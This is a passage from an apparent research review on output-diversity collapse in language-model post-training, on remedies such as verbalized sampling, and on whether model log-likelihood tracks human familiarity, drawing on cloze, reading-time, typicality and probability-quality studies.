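The KL-regularised objective can narrow a model's output even if raters have no preference for familiar text. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, for any reason. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is then ln(1.5), or 0.41. If the base model gave the answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the trained model produces A 98% of the time, and the 40% who preferred B almost never see it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge earlier work on this amplification of majority tastes and argue that typicality bias makes it worse.

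GX-Chen and colleagues describe the general problem as linear differences in reward becoming exponential differences in probability. To fix this, they raise the rewards of good responses that the reference model makes unlikely, until all the good responses have the same probability at the optimum. This corrects for the base model's bias towards certain responses, whether or not raters share that bias.

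Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to the way models learn from their own samples. Let p_i be the current probability of outcome i, and let a_i be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. If training simply maximises the average reward, then in an idealised setting:

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

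Suppose two outcomes have the same above-average reward. The model samples the more common one more often, so that outcome gets the larger update and becomes more common still. (If all outcomes had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model wouldn't change.) Sinha and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional grid with several equally high peaks of reward. Ordinary training put most of the probability on one peak. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome had come up, the model covered all the peaks. The experiment used no human ratings, so human taste can't have caused the collapse.

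Their equation leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, a model that reached its optimum would return equally rewarded outcomes to their original odds, according to GX-Chen and colleagues' result. The feedback loop therefore matters most when the penalty is weak or training stops early.

Much of the loss of diversity happens before preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the open model family Olmo 3 through three training routes. The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

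| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | the only stage | 93% |

The Think model learned in SFT from the reasoning of only two other models, while the Instruct model's data came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains why Think lost more variety at that stage, although Instruct's SFT began from the Think model, so the comparison isn't independent. Part of the loss was welcome because it came from wrong answers disappearing. When the researchers compared correct answers alone, only 38% of the drop remained on one programming benchmark, but 83% remained on an instruction-following benchmark.

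On a story-writing task, the Think route reduced diversity of meaning from 0.54 to 0.20, while diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. If a preference for familiar phrasing were the main cause of the reduction, diversity of wording would probably have fallen too.

Zhang and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this. They asked successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model to write poems and scored the diversity of the results. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT version 20.8% and the DPO version 10.8%, so about 70% of the total loss in diversity happened before any training on preference pairs. Nik Khah and Bahreini's models likewise became more predictable mainly during SFT.

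SFT can make a model's output more varied as well as less. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that the more closely a model fitted its instruction data, the less varied its output became, and that adding examples made this worse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) report nearly the opposite in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They trained four models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models had started out giving matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents, and with enough data all four came close to the human rate. The results probably differ because a model becomes about as varied as the data it learns from, and the surveys covered thousands of different people while the instruction data was narrower.

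Typicality bias could still affect SFT indirectly. Developers may select example answers that sound conventional, or take them from models that preference training has already narrowed. To isolate the bias's effect, a researcher could train two copies of one SFT model on the same preference data but subtract the estimated typicality term from the reward for one of them. The difference in variety between the two copies would be the part of the lost variety that typicality bias explains.

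### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke, and picks among them. The prompt can also ask for responses with probabilities below some threshold, and they found that lower thresholds gave more varied output. The method may need a capable model. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from it as smaller ones, and when Nik Khah and Bahreini requested stories in a similar way from a 7-billion-parameter model, the stories were no less predictable than usual.

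In theory, the method works because a collapsed model's most likely response differs between kinds of prompt. A fully collapsed model answers a request for one joke with the same joke every time. If asked for a list, it gives the same list of several jokes, and if asked for a distribution, it gives the same set of jokes with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove only that this last answer can encode the base model's distribution. They assume that the stated probabilities are accurate, which has to be tested by experiment.

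In one such experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked for the name of a US state. Direct requests produced California 95% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a public training collection (KL divergence 0.12).

The creative writing experiment compared direct requests, plain lists and verbalized sampling, with 30 responses to each prompt. The scores are percentages, and a higher score means the responses vary more in meaning.

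| Task | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list accounts for 59% to 89% of the improvement, plausibly because the first joke is already in the model's context when it writes the second, and lists of jokes seldom contain repeats. In human ratings of stories, most of the improvement came from also asking for probabilities. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, people rated pairs of stories 2.74 with direct requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with verbalized sampling.

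Other researchers have found the same advantage without assuming anything about familiarity. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o on 100 opinion-poll questions. They measured error as total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match with the poll and 1 for no overlap. The error was 0.46 when GPT-4o gave single answers as 100 simulated respondents, and 0.22 when it was asked once for the whole distribution. Jang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's failure to draw answers at random. Even when the prompt told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A every time, which can be explained without a preference for familiar text. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found stated distributions more accurate for most general-purpose models, but not for models trained specially to imitate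 human behaviour. One of those, Centaur-70B, ranked second when it gave individual answers and last when it stated distributions.

Prompting recovers only part of the lost diversity. With verbalized sampling, the DPO version of Tulu 3 regained about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories in one conversation helped, but diversity stayed below that of base models. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting can't solve the problem, but the only change they tried at that stage was to switch off the model's written reasoning.

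Zhang and colleagues' argument for verbalized sampling starts from a model that has already collapsed, and it doesn't depend on what caused the collapse. The method would work equally well if the cause were a narrow set of SFT examples, a small β or a feedback loop in training. Its success is therefore not evidence that raters favour familiar text, or that log-likelihood measures familiarity.

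## Checking the score against human readers

A base model's probabilities may not match what readers expect. To check, psychologists of language ask people to continue a sentence and compare their answers with the model's predictions, or they time people reading and test whether they slow down at words the model gives a low probability.

### Completing sentences

The cloze probability of a word is the share of people who supply it when asked to continue a sentence. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared cloze probabilities with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open base models that differ in size but share their training data. They used an existing collection of 3,085 English sentence beginnings, each with answers from at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a",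 people's top answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters ranked "swarm" and "bee" highest, followed by two tokens that probably begin "hive" and "wasp", and then "colony".

Across the whole collection, that model's probabilities had a correlation of about 0.49 with people's, so they account for roughly a quarter of the variation. On average, the match was good for words that everyone or almost no one supplied. For words in between, the model's probabilities were too low. Words that three in four people supplied, for example, got a probability near 0.25. The true shortfall may be larger, because Jacobs and Grobol counted only the first token of each answer, and the first token is at least as probable as the whole word.

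The shortfall depends on how predictable each word is, so it may not cancel when a researcher compares two responses of equal length, and it can favour one over the other.

Among models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones generally matched people better. Jacobs and Grobol think this is because larger models depend less on which words often occur together and more on meaning. To test this, they compared the models and people's answers with n-gram statistics, which count how often each sequence of n words occurs in a collection of text. The rank correlation with five-word statistics was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model, 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and only 0.18 for people's answers.

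Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, tested three smaller models on the same sentences. The best of them, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, correlated at 0.43 with people's answers, and the agreement was weaker for words that few people supplied. But the same model correlated at 0.92 with GPT-2. Two base models can therefore agree closely while both differ from people in the same way, so the similar values of α from Llama and GLM don't show that either model's probabilities match what raters expect.

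Completion studies have their own weaknesses. People have time to think, and each gives only one word. Nearly all the sentence beginnings in this collection were seven to ten words long, far shorter than a typical chatbot prompt.

The task also can't measure the probability of rare words. If people shared the invented probabilities from the film example, about eight in 100 would continue "It was a bit" with "long", but you would need 2,500 people to expect one "damp". Most completion studies would record the probability of words like "damp" as zero, even though such words can account for much of the difference in log-likelihood between two responses.

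### Why surprising words take longer to read

Reading times don't have this problem, because researchers can time people on any word, however rare. The usual reason for expecting surprisal to predict these times is surprisal theory. As people read, they form expectations about how the sentence will go on and what it means. A likely word leaves those expectations mostly intact, while an unlikely one forces the reader to revise them. The theory treats surprisal as the size of that revision, so that:

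effort ∝ −log P(word | preceding words)

In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. Researchers then fit one regression that predicts these times from simple features such as word length, and another that also includes surprisal. A language model's "fit" to readers is how much its surprisals improve the predictions.

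*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) summarises evidence that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages, and that reading time rises linearly with surprisal in more than 2.2 million measurements from six English datasets.

The effect is small, though. *Why are language models less surprised than humans* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites an estimate of about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time for each bit (0.69 nats) of surprisal under GPT-2. In the equally correct HelpSteer pairs, a gap of one standard deviation was 0.62 nats per token. If the estimate holds for these responses, that gap adds about 1.8 milliseconds per token, or a third of a second over a 200-token response that takes most of a minute to read. If raters prefer probable text because it is easier to read, either they respond to very slight differences in ease or surprisal affects ease in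 ways that don't show up in reading times.

Text can also be hard to read even when its surprisal under a model is not very high. Most people who read "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef" first assume that the girl is feeding the lamb, and have to start again at "was", when it turns out that someone fed lamb to her. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the difficulty. In the experiment that Timkey and colleagues describe, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words in the ambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was only about 4 bits higher, which predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

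Timkey and colleagues tested whether models predict too small a delay because they can keep many readings of a sentence open at once. They used models that build explicit grammatical analyses and limited how many each could keep, down to a single one. The predicted delay grew but stayed far below the delay in human readers. Sentences like this are rare in chatbot responses, but they show that a rater can like a response less because of awkward syntax that barely changes its log-likelihood.

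Model surprisal usually predicts reading times better than cloze probability does. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, compared the two on six measures from English readers. On four, GPT-2's surprisal improved the prediction when cloze was already included, and cloze added nothing to GPT-2. They then degraded GPT-2's probabilities in three ways, by:

- estimating them from samples, as many as there were human answers
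- giving words with similar meanings, such as "couch" and "sofa", the same probability
- keeping only frequent words

Each change made the fit worse, and with the limited samples GPT-2 lost its advantage over cloze, so part of that advantage comes from the small number of people in completion studies. Nair and Oh also warn that nobody yet knows whether people's expectations distinguish "couch" from "sofa" as finely as the model's probabilities do. If they don't, two near-synonyms may feel equally familiar to a rater even when their log-likelihoods differ.

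### Larger models fit readers worse

For years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) reported an early exception in *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, after testing 111 models in English and 111 in Japanese. In English, lower perplexity went with a better fit to readers (rank correlation −0.87), but among Japanese models with a perplexity below 400, it went with a worse fit (0.53).

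The same reversal then appeared in English with larger models. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, the largest with 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people reading stories and eye-tracking data from ten people reading newspaper editorials. In every family, each increase in model size made the fit to these data worse.

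The amount of training data mattered as much as model size. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) tested eight Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. All eight had learned from the same text in the same order, and their developers had saved copies throughout training. Most models' scores predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, when model size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, each larger model predicted reading times less well than the smaller ones.

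Brain imaging shows a similar decline. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) used the same three model families to predict activity in the brain's language areas. In one dataset, 78 people listened to stories, and in the other, small groups read short passages. Larger models predicted brain activity less accurately in both. The reading result is weaker because it was no longer statistically significant when they averaged the data across people.

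### Rare words and superhuman memory

Oh and Schuler's 2022 analysis suggests that larger models go wrong on nouns, adjectives and especially names. People spent longer on these words than the models' surprisals predicted, and the error grew with model size. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) divided the words in four collections of reading times into five groups by frequency. As models grew, fit to reading times declined most for the rarest fifth, because larger models predicted those words too well.

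The training history fits this account. Pythia models of every size learned to predict common words first and rare words later, and larger models learned to predict the rare words more accurately. Larger models also made more use of distant context. When Oh and colleagues limited the models to the last few dozen tokens or fewer, the surprisal of rare words rose most for the largest models.

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, trace the problem to two kinds of memory. One is long-term memory, which is what a model retains from training. A child growing up with English meets at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. A large model can therefore complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers can't. Oh and Linzen expect the same for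 idioms from many dialects and for famous documents that few people know by heart.

Readers forget the exact words of earlier paragraphs, but a language model can still use every token that fits in its context. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, tracked people's eye movements as they read a text twice. When the model's context included the text from the first reading, its surprisal for the second was close to zero and no longer predicted reading times. Surprisal computed without the first reading still predicted them.

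Oh and Linzen recommend training models on human amounts of text and limiting their access to earlier words. Several experiments they review found that such limits improve the fit to reading times, although they cite one in which a fading memory worsened the fit. They describe the evidence for their account as preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts rather than texts designed to test memory.

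### Do readers rely on pairs of words?

Michaelov and Levy (2026) argue in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that readers' eye movements depend mainly on simple word-sequence statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the one before it.

Their reason is that the eyes usually leave a word in under 250 milliseconds, while the N400, a brain response linked to activating a word's meaning, occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person first sees the word. The eyes often move on before the reader has fully worked out how the previous words fit together, so any prediction that guides eye movements must use something simpler than that full analysis.

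Michaelov and Levy computed surprisal from n-gram counts in six large text collections. Single-word and two-word statistics generally correlated most strongly with reading times, and longer sequences did worse. The researchers then followed three families of language models through training. For the time people spent on a word when first reading it, the models' correlation with readers rose and fell with their similarity to two-word statistics. These two quantities had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 in every family and both sets of readers. This result isn't decisive, because many things change together as a model trains, and any of them could produce a high correlation.

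The explanation doesn't fully account for Chinese data. For *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (October 2026), Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three eye-tracking datasets. The table gives the improvement in predicting the total time readers spent on each word, averaged over the later part of training. Higher values are better, but they can be compared only within a row because the datasets differ in size.

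| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models fitted readers better on the novel, while small or medium-sized models fitted best on the other texts. The largest model moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount on the novel and the news reports. Yet between its best fit and the end of training, it lost only 3% of that fit on the novel, compared with 24% on the news. Moving away from simple statistics is therefore not enough to make a model fit readers worse. Genre may matter, but with only one novel in the comparison, Zhu and colleagues can't separate the effect of genre from the effects of the novel's other features.

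These explanations are compatible. A model that has learned many facts will predict rare names well, which will make its predictions differ more from two-word statistics. But the explanations have different implications for using log-likelihood to measure familiarity. If the problem is that models have learned too many facts, one that has learned fewer would give a better measure. If eye movements reflect only the quickest and shallowest part of reading, a poor fit to them is weak evidence about how well log-likelihood measures the familiarity of a whole paragraph.

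### The case for larger models

The main evidence on the other side is the completion results, in which larger models matched people's answers better. Choosing a word to complete a sentence is arguably closer to a rater's considered judgement than eye movements are.

Slower measures of reading give this some support. A language model computes its prediction in a series of steps called layers, and researchers can extract a rough prediction from each. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) did this for 21 models in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, and found that the inner layers of large models fitted human reading data at least as well as small models did. The best layer depended on the task. On one set of stories, predictions from fairly early layers improved the fit to self-paced reading times by 23.8 points, against 7.1 for the last fifth of the layers. When people read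 the same stories in the maze task, where they choose which of two words continues the sentence, the early layers improved the fit by 4.3 points and the last ones by 31.8.

The usual log-likelihood, which comes from the final layer, fits quick reading poorly but can fit slower choices well. Michaelov and Levy likewise note that more capable models are worse at predicting reading times but better at predicting some other measures of language processing. The brain-imaging result contradicts this pattern, so the difference between fast and slow measures doesn't explain everything.

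The completion evidence also comes from models much smaller than Zhang and colleagues' Llama scorer, which has 405 billion parameters. Jacobs and Grobol tested nothing above 2.8 billion, and the largest model in the English reading-time studies had 66 billion. Lin and Schuler expect newer and larger models to fit substantially worse, but they didn't test one as large as the Llama scorer.

### Predictable to the model, new to the rater

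Some mismatch between model and reader is harmless. If the model randomly overestimates how expected some words are and underestimates others, the errors partly cancel when averaged over the many tokens in a response. Any remaining random error would tend to shrink α, so raters' real preference for familiar text could be stronger than estimated.

The errors on names and facts are systematic, however. Suppose one chatbot says Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, which is correct, and another says Memphis, where he lived for most of his life. A large model should give "Tupelo" a much higher probability. Many raters would find "Memphis" more familiar but still prefer "Tupelo" after looking it up. The regression would count this as a preference for typical text, even though the raters chose the less familiar answer because it was correct.

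Matching responses on correctness removes the most obvious differences in accuracy, but the log-likelihood of a model trained on trillions of words can still reflect differences too small to change the five-point score. The more facts a model has learned, the more its log-likelihood measures whether a statement is true as well as how ordinary it sounds.

Copied text causes a related problem when a prompt includes a passage, as many in HelpSteer do. Once a response starts to repeat a sentence from the passage, a large model can predict the rest almost perfectly, but a rater who skimmed the passage may not recognise the sentence. On such prompts, a high score may partly measure how much the response copies. Raters might well prefer copying in a summary, because it avoids mistakes.

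In the preference datasets, the counts of wins tended to be slightly higher under the larger model in a family. If raters simply liked what was easy to read, one might expect the smaller models to do better, since their surprisals fit reading times better. The larger models could have an advantage because they are better at recognising good answers, or because raters' expectations are reflected more in how people complete sentences than in how their eyes move while reading. The differences are too small to decide between these explanations, but scoring the same pairs with a model trained on only two billion tokens would be an easy further test.

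Even a perfect match on both checks would not show that the score measures how familiar a text feels. A completion study measures which word people would choose, and a reading-time study measures how long they take to read. A reader can move quickly through a plainly written account of something new, or slowly through a half-remembered poem. Oh and Linzen propose timing people as they read factual sentences and asking whether they already knew the facts, which would begin to connect reading behaviour with familiarity.

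### One score for many readers

Most of these studies average over readers, who differ a good deal. Haller, Bolliger and Jäger (2024), in *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, found that surprising words slow fluent readers down less than other readers. They suggest that less fluent readers may rely more on prediction, while experienced readers take in unexpected words with little effort. Some language models also predicted the reading times of particular groups better than other models did. A base model's scores may therefore match one group of raters better than another.

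Expertise changes what people expect. Oh and Linzen describe a study by Škrjanec and Demberg in which extra training on biology and physics textbooks made models better at predicting how experts in those subjects read, but too much of this training made the predictions worse again.

Age and first language also affect which phrases feel familiar to a reader. A 20-year-old and a 70-year-old have heard different idioms, and someone who learned English as an adult may know the English technical terms used in their job better than English nursery rhymes. Nair and Oh used only native English speakers, so their results may not hold for a group of raters that includes many second-language readers.

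The base model's single score can't reflect these differences. When a dataset records which rater made each judgement, researchers can check how much the differences matter by estimating α separately for groups who should find different things familiar, such as doctors and non-doctors rating medical answers. If raters favour what is familiar to them, the two groups should disagree most about answers full of medical terms, which the model may predict easily but only the doctors know well.

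## Where a probable response is not a typical one

Even if a base model's probabilities exactly matched a reader's expectations, that reader could still find a very probable response odd or an improbable one ordinary.

### The most probable text is a strange one

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of flips is all heads, but hardly anyone would expect to see it. The table gives the numbers for 100 flips.

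| Heads | Log-likelihood of one such sequence | Surprisal per flip (nats) | Number of such sequences | Chance of that many heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −51.1 | 0.51 | 1 | 7 in 10^23 |
| 80 | −59.2 | 0.59 | 5 × 10^20 | 0.001% |
| 60 | −67.3 | 0.67 | 1 × 10^28 | 8% |
| 40 | −75.4 | 0.75 | 1 × 10^28 | 0.002% |

Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 100 times. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less probable than all heads. But there are so many sequences with about 60 heads that a real run nearly always produces one of them.

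Information theory calls such runs typical. The coin's entropy, H, is its average surprisal per flip, here 0.67 nats. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) defines a typical sequence of N flips as one whose surprisal per flip is within a small margin, ε, of the entropy:

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) × log p(sequence) ≤ H + ε

The typical set contains every sequence that meets this condition. For a long run of flips, the set has nearly all the probability, and its sequences are about equally probable. With an ε of 0.1, the all-heads sequence is outside the set because its surprisal is too low.

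The same reasoning suggests that a text can be untypical because its log-likelihood is too high. This is only an analogy, since Meister and colleagues point out that most neural language models don't meet the conditions of the formal theory.

A language model's most probable response can be atypical. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) searched for the most probable response that the base model LLaMA-7B could give to each of 1,000 instructions. That response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions.

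A better model would not necessarily fix this. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2^100 equally good abstracts, and a perfect model gives each the same tiny probability. Suppose also that one time in a trillion, the training data has one of ten equally common faulty outputs, such as a blank page, in place of the abstract. Each faulty output then has a probability of 1 in 10 trillion, which is still about 10^17 times that of any one good abstract. A blank page could therefore be the model's most probable output even though the model would almost never produce one.

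If typicality were measured by total log-likelihood, an empty reply would therefore be the most typical answer to most instructions. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because LLaMA's most probable response sometimes just repeated the prompt.

The most probable text can also be better than a typical one. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. A typical story has about ten errors. The most probable stories have none, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong, yet only about one story in 38,000 is free of errors. (The paper gives this chance as 10^−100, which is really the chance that every word contains an error.)

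Comparing candidates of the same length avoids much of this problem. Yoshida and colleagues searched a translation model and a story model for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens. Nearly all of these outputs were fluent, apart from the very shortest. A researcher who compares two full responses of similar length therefore needn't worry about the empty reply.

### Rated quality rises and then falls

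People also give lower ratings to text that is too probable. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked 146 people to rate 100 machine-written continuations with a wide range of likelihoods. Average ratings rose with log-likelihood until it reached about −58, then fell.

The most probable continuations tended to repeat themselves or the prompt, which lowers perplexity. For a prompt that began a news item about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that soon began copying the prompt had −14. At the low end of the range, gibberish after a sentence about a phone menu had −229.

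Meister and colleagues tested whether the best text has a surprisal close to the model's entropy. They generated stories and news summaries in several ways, from random sampling to a search for high-probability text, and collected ratings of more than 3,000 examples. For each prompt, they estimated the model's entropy from 100 random samples. The surprisal of human-written texts and of the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts were often much more predictable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had higher average ratings than the rest.

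Fewer than 5% of the texts were on the improbable side of that range, so the study provides good evidence that people dislike overly predictable text but little evidence about improbable text.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies the same idea to single words, proposing that each word in natural text has a surprisal close to the average expected at that point. A very predictable word is typical after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", which has only one sensible continuation. A run of equally predictable words would be atypical in the middle of a story, where many continuations are plausible.

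In February 2026, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) reported a much weaker curve for fiction. Sui used 28 language models to measure the surprisal of human-written stories, including some from *The New Yorker*, and compared it with scores for writing quality. In 34% of model-dataset combinations, the quality of human-written text rose and then fell as surprisal increased. Quality peaked at about two standard deviations above the average surprisal, so across most of the writing, less probable text scored better.

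The correlation between surprisal and quality was very weak, averaging 0.07, which accounts for about half a percent of the variation. Allowing for a curved relationship explained less than one percentage point more.

The quality scores also came from a reward model trained on experts' preferences, and no person rated these passages for the study. If the reward model gives higher scores to unusual wording regardless of quality, the result partly reflects that bias. The software gave accurate probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so Sui used rough values for the others. The most surprising words, which matter most at the improbable end of the curve, therefore have the least reliable probabilities.

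The best defence of log-likelihood is that two competent answers to the same prompt avoid both extremely high and extremely low log-likelihoods. In the experiments by Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, fewer than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples had a log-likelihood past the turning point, so two random samples would nearly always both be in the range where ratings rise with likelihood.

This rules out empty replies and endless loops, but preference data isn't randomly sampled from a base model. Chatbot developers train their models in ways that make their writing more predictable, and often use settings that exclude unlikely tokens. Both practices move responses towards the turning point. The positive α from HelpSteer suggests that most of its responses were not past that point, although the published regressions fit only a straight line.

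Researchers can check for a peak by adding a squared term to the regression. If ℓ is the per-token log-likelihood of a response, then for two equally good responses:

log-odds that A beats B = a × (ℓ_A − ℓ_B) + b × (ℓ_A² − ℓ_B²)

If b is negative, raters like responses best when ℓ is −a / (2b). With invented values of −2 for a and −0.5 for b, the peak is at −2 nats per token. A response at the peak would beat one at either −1 or −3 about 62% of the time.

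### One idea, many wordings

A language model gives probabilities to exact strings of words, and most ideas can be put in more than one way. Holtzman, West and colleagues point out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that the different wordings of an idea share its probability. An idea with many wordings can therefore be common even though each wording is improbable.

Suppose 60% of replies to "How was the film?" say it was too long, in twelve equally common wordings. Another 10% say "I fell asleep", always in those words.

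| Idea | Share of replies | Wordings | Probability of each wording | Log-likelihood of each wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was too long | 60% | 12 | 5% | −3.00 |
| I fell asleep | 10% | 1 | 10% | −2.30 |

The complaint about length is six times as common as the one about falling asleep, but it can be worded in many ways, and each wording has only half the probability of "I fell asleep". Using log-likelihood to measure how typical an idea is would therefore rank the less common complaint as more typical.

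Holtzman and colleagues found an example with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. After "The bar closed because", the ending "it was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16, and "it was 3:30AM" had one of about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the first ending is about 55 times as probable, although both give nearly the same reason. When the researchers instead scored "the bar closed" after each reason, the log-likelihood was about −12 both times.

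To correct for the effect, they divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "because". On one set of science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33% to 58%. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 58% to 54%, while scoring answers by their average log-probability per token raised it to 77%.

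Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains to removing competition between wordings, but their most direct test gives this explanation only mixed support. They reversed every question in a dataset about causes and effects, so that the scored text was the same for both options. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of plain probability, the reversal should have raised it. Accuracy rose for four sizes of model, fell for three and stayed the same for one.

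Like SLOR's correction for word frequency, this correction is a poor choice for measuring familiarity because it removes the effect of how common an answer is in general.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the competition can't change the result if the probability left for all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. If a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains, so "puddle" would reach only 0.45 even if all of that belonged to its synonyms. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and gave instruction-trained models two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the predictions.

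That reply works for multiple-choice questions, but a chatbot's prompt has no list of permitted responses. A 200-token response averaging a log-likelihood of −1.5 nats per token has a probability of e^−300. Almost all the probability is on other strings, so the rule can't exclude an effect.

A better defence is that both responses in a pair lose probability in this way, and the losses partly cancel. Suppose each response has ten sentences and 200 tokens. If every sentence in A has 20 equally likely wordings and every sentence in B has five, the split lowers A's log-likelihood by about 30 nats and B's by about 16. The difference of 14 nats is only 0.07 per token, compared with a standard deviation of 0.62 in the matched HelpSteer pairs. But if total log-likelihood is used, the same 14 nats make B about a million times as probable as A.

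Raters also read particular words, so a score for the exact wording is suited to testing whether they favour familiar phrasing, but it can mislead if the claim is that they favour familiar ideas. For example, stories written by the Think version of Olmo 3 became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. Measures based on meaning are better suited to that kind of change.

### Good examples and likely words

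Psychologists measure typicality by asking people. In a 1975 study, Eleanor Rosch had 209 people rate how good an example each item was of its category. They rated robins and canaries as better examples of birds than penguins and emus. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) gives another example from the same ratings, in which an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash.

*Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) summarises how Rosch and Carolyn Mervis explained such ratings. Typical members share many properties with the rest of their category and few with members of other categories. In this explanation, a chicken is a poor example of a bird partly because it can't fly, and how often people mention chickens doesn't matter.

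Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, compared Rosch's ratings with language models' probabilities. They gave each model a phrase such as "A robin is a" and recorded the probability of the word "bird". Across 565 items in ten categories, the rank correlation between the two was 0.24 to 0.41, depending on the model. The lowest figure came from a model that only counts sequences of up to five words, but several small neural models did little better, so part of the match may come from stock phrases. Larger models generally matched people's ratings better.

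In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 50 randomly altered copies of each model. The correlations were lower than for the single models and varied widely between categories. Even for categories that were common in the training text, typicality accounted for at most about 20% of the variation in probability. Models that predict the next word, as base models do, matched people less well than models that fill in blanks.

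Roberts and colleagues also found no correlation between an item's typicality and how often it appeared in the training text of BERT, one of the models. This is a problem for log-likelihood as a measure of typicality, because a response that names a frequently mentioned item tends to score higher whether or not the item is a good example of its category.

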